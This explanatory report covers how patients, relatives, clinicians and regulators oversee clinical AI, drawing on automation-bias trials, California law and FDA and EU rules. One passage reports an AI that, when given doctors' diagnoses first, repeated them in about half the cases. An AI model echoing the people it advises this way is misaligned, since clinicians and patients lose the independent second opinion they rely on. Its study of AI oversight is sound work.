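# Patients and the public in the oversight of clinical AI decisions

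## How AI enters medical decisions and who can check it

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning or a statistical model to inform or make a decision about a patient's care. It reads scans, estimates which hospital patients are about to get worse, drafts medical notes, advises on diagnosis, ranks people waiting for an organ and screens claims for insurers. Much of it is already in routine use. ASTP (2025), the US federal office for health technology policy, reports that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, most often to forecast the course or risks of an inpatient's illness.

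Oversight means checking a decision or a system with some power to question, change or stop it. Health professionals are mainly responsible for overseeing clinical AI. BMJ Future Health (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. This arrangement is usually called "clinician in the loop", and patients mostly have no role in it. In many current deployments, patients receive AI-supported recommendations without clear notice that AI was involved, according to *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, and there is no settled standard for what they should be told about its role.

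It is an open question whether patients, their relatives and the wider public should hold powers of their own. Yu (2026) argues in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* that patients' ability to question AI can work as a safety mechanism throughout care, not only as an ethical principle at the moment of consent. How far this holds depends on the kind of AI, what patients want to question, and what power they have to do so.

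### Six kinds of clinical AI

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of software that looks for signs of disease in scans. The trial included 105,934 women in Sweden. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software first scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also highlighted suspicious areas, and the arrangement cut the radiologists' workload by 44%, The ASCO Post reports. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% with ordinary double reading, and raised no more false alarms. The rate of cancers that surfaced between screening rounds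 was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. AusDoc's headline presents that gap as a 12% cut, but it could easily be chance, and the trial showed only that AI-supported reading was no worse on this measure.

Hospitals commonly predict risk with early warning scores, which combine routine vital signs and laboratory results into a number meant to show which patients are about to deteriorate. The usual measure of such a score is the probability that it ranks a patient who will deteriorate above one who will not, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. According to *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, commonly used scores reach 0.62 to 0.78 and often detect fewer than a quarter of events, partly because staff enter the underlying data late or inconsistently.

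An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the note. Meijer and de Jong (2026), in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, describe the one in their Amsterdam heart clinic. The doctor asks the patient for permission, then records the conversation on a smartphone. Speech recognition transcribes it, and within about a minute a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) adds a draft to the record for the doctor to correct and sign. The doctors spent about 30% less time on documentation per visit. They also found errors that no human typist would make. The scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care, and one draft advised a heart patient who had only described a history of cancer to continue chemotherapy. A scribe makes no medical decisions, but the next clinician may well act on what is in the note.

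Other language models give advice directly. AI Consult, a tool in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics, checks a clinician's notes in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old who seemed to have a cold. After a yellow prompt pointed to the raised heart rate, the clinician listened again and heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the tool with 9,691 patients. Expert reviewers rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group more highly, but the rate of treatment failure within 14 days did not differ significantly between the groups. Clinicians were free to ignore the tool. In a sample of 1,000 red alerts, they followed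 the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

Allocation scores determine who gets the first offer of a scarce treatment. The MELD score for liver transplants estimates, mainly from blood tests, how likely a patient is to die within three months without a new liver, and patients with higher scores generally move ahead in the queue. Insurers use screening tools to help decide whether to pay for care. US insurers have used one called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will need nursing-facility care after leaving hospital, and they can compare that estimate with the stay the patient's doctors request.

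Outside checks on clinical AI vary by tool. Regulators treat diagnostic software in radiology as a medical device. Hospitals often build their own emergency-department risk scores without regulation, and the language models used in primary care are often general-purpose products that no medical regulator has examined, as BMJ Future Health notes.

### What there is to oversee

A patient who objects to "the AI" may be objecting to a decision about their care, to how a system performs across a hospital, or to a rule or value judgement inside the system. Each objection calls for different evidence and remedies.

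*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. Its example is software that looks for bleeding in head CT scans. The radiologist checks the output for each scan and overrides it in the report if it is wrong. A clinical safety officer watches for patterns over weeks, such as a growing number of missed bleeds, which the radiologist may never see because each error looks like a one-off. The clinical lead can suspend the software for certain patients and report the fault to the vendor. Healthcare Dive reports that among US hospitals with predictive AI, 82% evaluated it for accuracy, 74% evaluated it for bias and 79% evaluated it after launch, though ASTP found that fewer did so for all or most of their models.

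The rule inside a system is harder to see, because a system can apply a questionable rule without any error. In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 inpatients, 20 will deteriorate. With a high alarm threshold, the hospital's risk score flags 50 patients and catches 10 of the 20. With a lower threshold, it flags 200 and catches 16. The lower threshold finds six more patients but adds 144 false alarms, or 24 for each extra patient found, and each false alarm takes a nurse away from somebody else. Statistics cannot settle whether finding the six extra patients justifies the added false alarms.

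Liu and Liu (2026), in *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, use the term "unclaimed decision" for a choice about a clinical AI system that nobody clearly takes responsibility for justifying to the public. The choice may concern the system's purpose, its threshold, the population it covers or the patients it puts first. Their example is software that sorts referrals. It doesn't diagnose anyone, but it changes who waits, and proof that it classifies accurately does not justify its definition of "urgent". They also point out that having power over one of these choices does not give someone power over the others. A patient may be able to decline an AI tool in the consulting room but still be in a queue that AI manages.

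### What an overseer needs

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a 2026 commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen. It names four conditions for effective human judgement: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations, and a practical ability to intervene. The commentary is about clinicians, but the conditions are a fair test of whether anyone can check a system. Knowledge includes where the system tends to fail as well as what it is for. Time is scarce in practice; the median consultation in the Kenyan trial lasted 11 minutes. Authority means that a challenge has to be taken into account, and the ability to intervene means that the challenge comes early enough to change the patient's care. A radiologist who may overrule the software but sees the scan only after surgery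 has authority but cannot intervene in time.

The table gives the usual position of five possible overseers. Law and local practice shift the details.

| | Knowledge | Time | Authority | Means to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Own symptoms and history; little about the system, often not even that it is there | Often ample, except in an emergency or severe illness | Over accepting treatment; seldom over the AI output | Questions, refusal, second opinion, complaint |
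| Relative | How the patient normally is; little about the system | Often hours at the bedside | Slight, unless acting as surrogate (deciding for a patient who cannot) | Alerting staff |
| Citizen | General values and experience; few technical details | Only with an organised occasion | None without a seat or a mandate | Public comment, voting for representatives |
| Clinician | Medicine and the patient; the system only in part | Minutes | Strong over the patient's care | Overriding an output, reporting a fault |
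| Regulator | The manufacturer's evidence; nothing about the individual patient | Months | Strong, but only over products within its remit | Refusing or withdrawing approval |

Nobody in the table meets all four conditions at all three levels: the single decision, the whole system and its built-in rules. Clinicians come closest for the single decision. But even they often show automation bias, deferring to software when other information contradicts it, according to extracts from a *Lancet* viewpoint that Pakenham-Walsh circulated in *Who's really in the loop?*. Citizens who want to study a product will first find that little is published about it. One review that Liu and Liu cite scored 1,012 FDA device summaries for transparency, and the average was 3.3 points out of 17. New rules could fairly quickly give patients and relatives authority and a means to intervene. Knowledge of the system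 is harder to supply, but relatives do not need it for some purposes, such as noticing that a father is not himself.

### From being told to holding a veto

The weakest power is disclosure, which means being told that AI is in use and so being able to ask about it. Consultation adds a chance to give an opinion, which the institution may disregard. A person who can trigger a review can make someone look again but can't decide the outcome. A vote gives a person a share in that decision, and a veto lets one person stop something without anyone else's agreement.

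This ordering comes from a "ladder of citizen participation" that the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein published in 1969. *User involvement in regulation*, a study of care inspections in England, describes the ladder's three main parts. The lowest is non-participation, the middle is "tokenism", where those in charge inform and consult people but keep the final say, and the top is "citizen power". *Patient involvement in diabetes care* uses a five-step version for health care, from hearing about decisions to taking part in formal decision-making. Carman, Dardess and colleagues (2013), in *Patient And Family Engagement*, apply a similar range to medical records. At the low end clinicians hand patients a printout, in the middle patients can read the whole record but not correct it, and at the high end they can add to and edit it.

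Carman and colleagues do not recommend the strongest role for every patient in every setting, and critics of Arnstein object that the ladder implies the strongest role is always best. A higher role also does not always bring more influence in practice. Carman and colleagues describe a US federal committee on health information technology that reserved three of its twenty seats for consumer representatives. The other seventeen members could always outvote them, so a single patient with the right to demand a second reading of a scan might have more effect on that scan than all three representatives had on policy.

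Liu and Liu propose giving patients' representatives more power over uses of AI that are more consequential or harder to avoid. For minor and easily avoidable uses, the representatives would give advice and receive a reasoned reply. For consequential uses, they would help set the conditions and the triggers for review. Where AI is high-impact or practically unavoidable, they would hold a delegated power to require reconsideration or pause the system. This power would be collective, so one patient could not switch off a service that others share. Nobody has yet tested the proposal.

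Any of these powers can be formal or informal. A role is formal when a law, a regulation or an institution's own rules establish it and oblige someone to respond when a person uses it. A patient has a formal role if the hospital must arrange a second reading on request, but not if a friendly radiologist agrees to take another look as a favor. A formal role can still be weak. Massachusetts requires its hospitals to have patient and family advisory councils, but a required council's advice can still be non-binding. A formal role also may not protect patients because, as Yu observes, an institution can issue a disclosure that nobody understands.

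### One patient's path

Ruth is a fictional 67-year-old patient who has missed two rounds of breast screening. Her family doctor refers her for a mammogram at a hospital that, in this example, uses AI at nearly every stage.

Software sorts incoming referrals by urgency and places Ruth's in the middle of the queue. She sees only an appointment date. If the hospital discloses the sorting, she can ask staff to reconsider her place, but she cannot change what the software counts as urgent, which someone decided before she arrived.

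A leaflet that comes with Ruth's appointment explains that AI will help to read her scan. She could decline and ask for two radiologists to read it instead. That option is useful only if the hospital can provide it without a long delay.

The software gives Ruth's mammogram a score of 10, so two radiologists examine it, and they call her back. If the score had been 6, only one would have examined it. Ruth can't take part in the reading, but once she has the result she can ask how the software was used, request the reasons, or seek another reading.

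Ruth's biopsy finds a small tumour, and her surgeon recommends an operation. An AI scribe drafts a note of their conversation. Ruth can question the recommendation, get a second opinion, and later read the note and ask for corrections. Her daughter Miriam, who was there, remembers that Ruth stopped taking a blood thinner in the spring and sees that the draft still lists it. Miriam can point this out if Ruth has agreed to share the record with her. If Ruth has private insurance, a screening tool may also delay payment for the operation, in which case she or her surgeon can appeal.

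On the night after surgery, Ruth's early warning score stays low, but her daughter Miriam finds her confused and short of breath. In some hospitals Miriam can call an urgent review team herself, while in others she can only urge the nurse to call. If Ruth becomes too ill to decide, Miriam may become her surrogate and gain the authority to make treatment decisions for her.

Back at home, Ruth can report the low score to the hospital or, if the software counts as a medical device, to the regulator. Until then, she and Miriam could influence only Ruth's own care. A report may also affect how the system handles later patients, depending on who reads it.

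## How well clinicians catch AI errors

Clinician review works differently depending on when the clinician sees the AI's output. A radiologist may see the software's marks before reading a scan, or may form a view first and then compare. In a third arrangement, the AI deals with the patient and a doctor checks its work afterwards. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a Google system of this kind with actors playing the patients. A chatbot asks about symptoms while a second program stops it from giving any diagnosis or advice. The system then drafts a medical note, a proposed diagnosis and a message to the patient. The doctor sees these next to the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks to see the patient. Across 60 simulated consultations, this arrangement led to better final decisions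 than having nurse practitioners, physician assistants or early-career doctors do the interviews under the same restrictions. The human interviewers were not used to those restrictions, and the researchers think the comparison probably understates what clinicians can do.

Lawmakers have practical reasons to rely on this kind of review. A national regulator can test a product and a hospital can test it on its own patients, but only the clinician in the room is likely to know the individual patient, as Price explains in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026). Clinicians already hold licences they can lose, so a legislature can make them responsible for AI outputs without creating a new agency. Health systems can also introduce AI quickly if someone is already there to catch its mistakes.

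### California's AB 1979

California adopted this approach in Assembly Bill 1979, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) explains that the law applies to health facilities, clinics, doctors' offices and group practices. When AI informs a patient's care, they must take "reasonable steps" to preserve a licensed professional's ability to exercise independent judgement. The law covers AI that helps with decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care, including tools that read scans or sort patients by urgency. It also bars these providers from letting AI do clinical work that requires a licence, or letting AI direct unlicensed staff to do it. Booking systems and appointment reminders are exempt.

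The April version of the bill was stricter. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), it required providers to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on an AI output, and that a professional exercised independent judgement when approving one. The California Hospital Association objected that hospitals would be legally responsible for something only the individual clinician can do. It added that hospitals use similar software just to find and sort patient records, and would have to prove that clinicians weren't relying solely on it. Legislators amended the bill, and the association's final position was neutral, according to its *Bill Tracker*.

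The final wording protects doctors' ability to judge, which is easier for a hospital to demonstrate than whether they use it. A hospital could give its doctors an override button and a policy that encourages them to use it, and they might still approve nearly every AI recommendation.

AB 1979 gives patients very little control over AI in their care. Companies that offer health chatbots to consumers must keep users' medical information confidential, as a doctor would. But the law gives patients no right to learn that a clinical tool is in use, refuse it or demand a second reading. Licensing boards enforce the clinical rules. If Ruth's hospital were in California, it would have to let her nurse disregard the low early warning score, but AB 1979 would not require anyone to tell Ruth or Miriam that the score existed.

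### What happens when the AI is wrong

The law assumes that clinicians who are free to reject a bad output will often do so. Researchers test this by knowingly giving clinicians wrong AI advice. In an early example, published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues had clinicians judge written cases using deliberately biased AI. The clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's output did not remove the effect, as *AI Consilium* (2026) recounts.

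Experience helps clinicians catch AI errors, but even experienced clinicians can still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions were simulated and nearly a third of the later ones were wrong, so the drop in ordinary practice could be much smaller.

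In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) used a commercial product and got a milder result. Nine radiologists in Munich looked for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. They read every scan once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart. The software raised a false alarm on ten of the scans. The three beginners rated the falsely flagged spots as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 with it. With the software, they also recommended more than twice as many follow-up MRI scans for these harmless spots. The three most experienced radiologists gave the "certainly normal" rating equally often with and without the software. But the beginners also gained the most from the software, finding 69% of the real aneurysms without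 it and all of them with it.

Language models pose a different problem because they can support a wrong answer with a convincing argument. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using language models and evaluating their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with the option of using ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% used them, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Both scores include the three cases with sound advice, so the loss on the cases with faulty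 advice was probably larger.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an AI answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong. Doctors kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the cited sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign how convincing the sources looked, but the results suggest that doctors are much worse at rejecting wrong AI advice when it looks well sourced.

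Better design can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases using advice from ChatGPT, again with errors planted in the advice for three. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard tests and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. The ratings came from three other language models, so these doctors relied partly on other AI systems to check ChatGPT's advice.

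Almost all of this evidence comes from experiments in which no real patient was at risk. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where a chatbot helped to prepare patients' consultations with specialists. The researchers found no systematic difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and those of doctors who did not. This is some evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot's output wholesale. But the researchers planted no errors, so they could not measure how many the doctors would have caught.

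### When clinicians and AI do better together

A clinician can be poor at catching the AI's errors and still make better decisions with its help, if the AI is usually right. In the dermatology study, the AI's answers led doctors to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists examined lung tissue with and without AI. Of 5,264 readings with AI, 477 were correct where the same pathologist's unaided reading had been wrong. The AI displayed a wrong answer in only 120 of the 5,264 readings, so the pathologists had few errors to catch.

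The best evidence from routine care is the Swedish mammography trial, in which screening with AI found more cancers than ordinary double reading. The software offered suggestions for radiologists to correct, but it also determined which scans needed two readers, and the overall gain does not measure how often radiologists caught its mistakes.

Whether doctors see the AI's opinion before or after giving their own may matter too. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave written cases to 70 US doctors. Those who used only conventional resources scored 75%. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own answers first scored 82%. The difference between these two AI groups could easily be due to chance. Among the doctors who answered first, seeing the AI's analysis raised the score for the final diagnosis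 and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

Everett and colleagues also found that the doctor's answers could influence the AI's, although the AI's analysis was supposed to be independent. When doctors entered their diagnoses first, the AI repeated all three in 48% of a sample of cases. When the AI went first, its list included all three of the doctor's later diagnoses in only 3% of cases. An AI that has already been given the doctor's diagnoses may therefore repeat them too often to be much use as a second opinion.

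### Why review becomes cursory and who gets the blame

In a busy clinic, accepting an AI's output is often easier than rejecting it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026), a critique in *The BMJ*, gives the example of a specialist who examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst, which the AI flags as probably cancer. If the specialist accepts this, the patient may have a biopsy they don't need. If the specialist overrides it, they have to document the reasons and reassure the patient, and they may be liable if the AI turns out to be right. Two of the nine radiologists in Munich said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI alarm for legal reasons even when they doubted it.

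Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that clinician review shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. Doctors who already work at the limits of their time and attention must then find errors in systems whose workings they cannot see. Price expects medical schools to improve doctors' knowledge of AI but thinks automation bias and rushed working conditions will persist, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026).

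Abulibdeh and colleagues, in a *Lancet* viewpoint whose summary Pakenham-Walsh circulated, also argue that clinicians' working conditions prevent serious scrutiny. They add that AI can spread existing inequities on a scale that no individual reviewer controls, and that a system of single, supposedly neutral reviewers will miss harms to people who face several kinds of disadvantage. A doctor may see only a few such patients in a year and have no way to notice that the tool often fails them. In their view, current rules make individuals responsible and obscure institutions' role. They would make the organisations that design and deploy AI more liable and give communities the power to suspend harmful systems.

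Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) describes AB 2575, a California bill that would have protected health workers from retaliation for following or rejecting AI advice. It would also have stopped developers, and organisations that deploy AI, from arguing that a clinician's failure to override an output broke the chain of responsibility for the harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it, citing an impractical standard of proof and the labor commissioner's lack of medical expertise. California requires hospitals to preserve clinicians' judgement, but it has not barred developers from arguing that a clinician should have overridden the AI.

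Reviewers may also get worse at catching errors as they use AI, which would weaken a check that hospitals could come to depend on. Researchers have documented a loss of skill among endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, after they worked with AI-assisted colonoscopy, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). A doctor who has become less able to find a growth without AI is also less able to notice one that the AI has missed.

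### The claim that AI does better alone

Some critics think clinician review can do harm. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026), Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines and managing chronic disease. They write that once AI is consistently better at such a task, a human who corrects it is likely to make the results worse.

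A doctor's review can improve the results of one AI and worsen those of a more accurate one. Suppose that an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and that a doctor corrects half of its errors but wrongly overrides 5% of its right answers. The doctor fixes 10 cases and spoils 4, so review helps. If the AI improves to 98 right answers, a doctor who reviews just as well fixes one case and spoils about five, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to override.

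Medical Economics describes two reviews of how people perform when working with AI. The first, from 2024, covered 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Adding AI helped where people alone had outperformed it, but where AI alone had outperformed people, the combination did worse than AI alone. The second, from 2025, covered 52 clinical studies and found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone. One possible reason is that people, especially experts, often distrust an algorithm's advice even when they know it is more accurate. Doctors may therefore accept some bad advice and reject some good advice for different reasons.

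Trials with language models partly support the claim. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported a randomised trial with 50 doctors. Doctors with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without access, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), 101 US generalists wrote care plans for cases that other doctors had referred to specialists for advice. Access to AI improved their plans, but they often left out its good recommendations and still scored below many AI systems working alone. Everett and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant difference between AI alone, which scored 87%, and doctors who worked with it.

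Medical Economics reports that MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic system, reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as doctors did on 56 difficult cases, at 19% lower cost per case. But the doctors could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet, and the comparison does not show what happens when a doctor reviews the system's answer.

Replies to the *JAMA* article mostly question how far such results apply to real care. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Axios that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). Sumant Ranji objects that doing better on a measurable task often does not improve patients' health (*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*). He cites the Kenyan trial, in which AI improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not significantly change the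 rate of treatment failure. The four authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations. Two of them also have a financial interest, as Neal Khosla runs the health AI company Curai Health and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

A reader made a further objection in a comment on a post by the oncologist Vinay Prasad, who finds the article's claim plausible. The reader points out that in most studies an expert has assembled and checked the case before the AI receives it, so the doctor has no false information to correct. Real records contain errors that staff copy from one note to the next. The reader describes one record that listed a patient as both pregnant and due for prostate cancer screening.

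The *JAMA* article's claim is well supported for some written cases but hasn't been shown to hold in ordinary care. If it holds there too, a second opinion from someone who has the same information as the AI but reasons less well will add little. Someone who can tell that the information is wrong could still be very useful, even if they aren't a doctor.

### What review catches and what it misses

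Clinicians are most useful when they can compare an AI's output with evidence of their own. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reports on X-rays of children with brittle bone disease. At least five radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 instances, and the radiologists were right in 76. The AI had missed a fracture in 52 of those 76 and had reported one that wasn't there in the other 24. The result shows that human disagreement can be a very good sign that the AI is wrong, though few hospitals can ask five radiologists to read an X-ray.

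Omissions are harder to notice than harmful recommendations. Wu and colleagues tested AI systems on 100 core cases and many variations of them, and found that omissions accounted for more than 80% of the potentially severe errors. A doctor reading a list of recommendations can cross out a dangerous drug, but has to think of a missing test independently, which takes time and knowledge.

Clinicians can also miss facts that only the patient knows. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a hypothetical 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient. The evidence does not clearly favour either course. The patient has had bad experiences with blood thinners and is worried about taking them again, but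 this may not appear in the data the AI uses. Asking the patient would reveal it, while asking a second doctor might not.

Reviewing one case at a time also rarely reveals a pattern of errors, and it cannot change a badly chosen alarm threshold.

Oversight powers for patients and relatives are therefore useful if they bring in information or objections that clinicians would otherwise miss, early enough to make a difference. Patients and relatives don't need to read scans better than radiologists to do this. But a mistaken challenge can delay good care or take up time that another patient needs. A fair comparison with clinician review has to count both the errors these powers correct and the sound decisions they disrupt.

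## What regulators check and how patients can report harm to them

Regulators assess the product itself, before it goes on sale and to some extent afterwards, whereas clinicians review one case at a time. Regulators can keep faulty software off the market or make the manufacturer correct it, which no doctor or patient can do alone. But much clinical AI falls outside their remit, and once a product is in use they depend heavily on other people to report problems.

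### From developer to patient in the United States

A manufacturer first works out whether its software is a medical device. In the US this depends mainly on the software's intended use, so a program for finding cancer on mammograms is a device and one that books appointments is not. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and most AI that reads scans is in class II, the middle one.

Class II devices usually reach the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. This means that it has the same purpose and that any new technology doesn't raise different questions about safety. For scan-reading software, the evidence is often a test on stored scans from patients whose diagnosis is known. The manufacturer reports how much disease the software found and how many false alarms it raised,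 and FDA staff decide whether to clear it. They seldom require a randomised trial like the Swedish one. A device with no equivalent on the market can take the "De Novo" route if its risk is low or moderate. Class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route.

The FDA's older rules were not designed for AI that keeps learning after release, as National Law Review explains. The agency now lets a manufacturer describe future changes, and how it will test them, in its application. If the FDA agrees to this plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Solaiman (2025), in *From Bench to Bedside*, describes FDA draft guidance from 2025 that also covers how manufacturers should watch for a loss of accuracy after release. He warns that adaptive software can drift without any deliberate change by the manufacturer. Even software that never changes can become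 less accurate when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to treat different patients.

The FDA has not yet settled its approach to generative AI, the kind that writes text. It published a discussion paper in August 2026 (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper would sort devices by how independently they act and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be, from tools that give patients information to systems that can start clinical orders themselves. The Chamber, a business federation, supports the approach but wants the FDA to leave out software that does not meet the legal definition of a device.

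### What falls outside

That definition excludes a good deal of software that affects patients' care. A 2016 law exempts software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four criteria (HIT Consultant, 2025). The software must not analyse images or signals such as heart rates. It must use existing medical information, support the clinician's decision without replacing it, and let the clinician independently review and understand its recommendations. Software that fails any of the four may count as a device.

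In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its reading of these criteria. Its earlier guidance had treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation rather than a list of options. Under the new guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This makes sense where the clinician can check the software's reasoning, but the exemption relies on clinician review, which often failed in the experiments with planted errors.

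Medical device rules generally don't cover insurers' screening tools, the scores that rank patients for organ transplants, or AI scribes that only draft notes. Some low-risk devices are covered but reach patients without an outside check. In the US, manufacturers can sell most class I devices without a 510(k) submission. In the EU, manufacturers of class I devices usually declare for themselves that their products meet the requirements. Solaiman argues that some devices reach the market without adequate checks, and that existing rules largely ignore patients and the protections medical law gives them.

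### Two sets of rules in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also starts from the intended purpose, but puts most diagnostic software in a class that needs outside approval. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm the patient, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. For these classes, the manufacturer compiles technical documents and a clinical evaluation, which an independent organisation called a notified body examines. If the notified body issues a certificate, the manufacturer can put a CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the EU. Afterwards the manufacturer must collect safety data and report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days, or sooner after a death.

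The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device needs a notified body's approval, so AI in a self-declared class I device is not high-risk on this ground. Manufacturers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them, and must help users stay aware of automation bias through the design. Hospitals must follow the instructions, keep the system's logs, monitor how it works and suspend its use if they think it poses a risk. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

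These duties cover most of what an overseer needs, but they leave out time. The results from AI-trained doctors in Pakistan also suggest that awareness of automation bias is a modest safeguard.

None of these high-risk duties applies to medical devices yet. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). All the Act's rules were originally due to apply by August 2, 2027 (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The duties for high-risk medical devices now start on August 2, 2028, according to the industry's trade association, MedTech Europe (2026). Products already on sale by then will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by a final deadline.

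The Act also has a separate list of high-risk uses, Annex III, which includes software that sorts emergency patients by urgency and software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health services. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives December 2, 2027 as the date when the high-risk rules start to apply to these uses. These uses carry a duty towards patients that ordinary AI medical devices do not.

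| Under the AI Act | High-risk medical devices | Annex III uses, such as emergency triage |
|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | August 2, 2028 | December 2, 2027 |
| Manufacturer must make human oversight possible | Yes | Yes |
| Hospital must assign competent overseers | Yes | Yes |
| Hospital must tell people that AI helps to decide about them | No | Yes |
| Anyone can complain to an authority about a breach | Yes | Yes |

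Even after 2028, the AI Act would therefore not require a hospital to tell Ruth that it uses AI to read her mammogram, though national law might. The right to an explanation in Article 86 is also limited to Annex III uses.

The amendments both delayed and weakened some duties. The Act originally required organisations to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but it now requires only that they take measures to support this knowledge. The amendments also narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude AI that serves only purposes such as convenience or efficiency. The manufacturer's stated purpose determines whether this exclusion applies. The European Commission can also waive AI Act requirements for medical devices where device law already protects people equally well.

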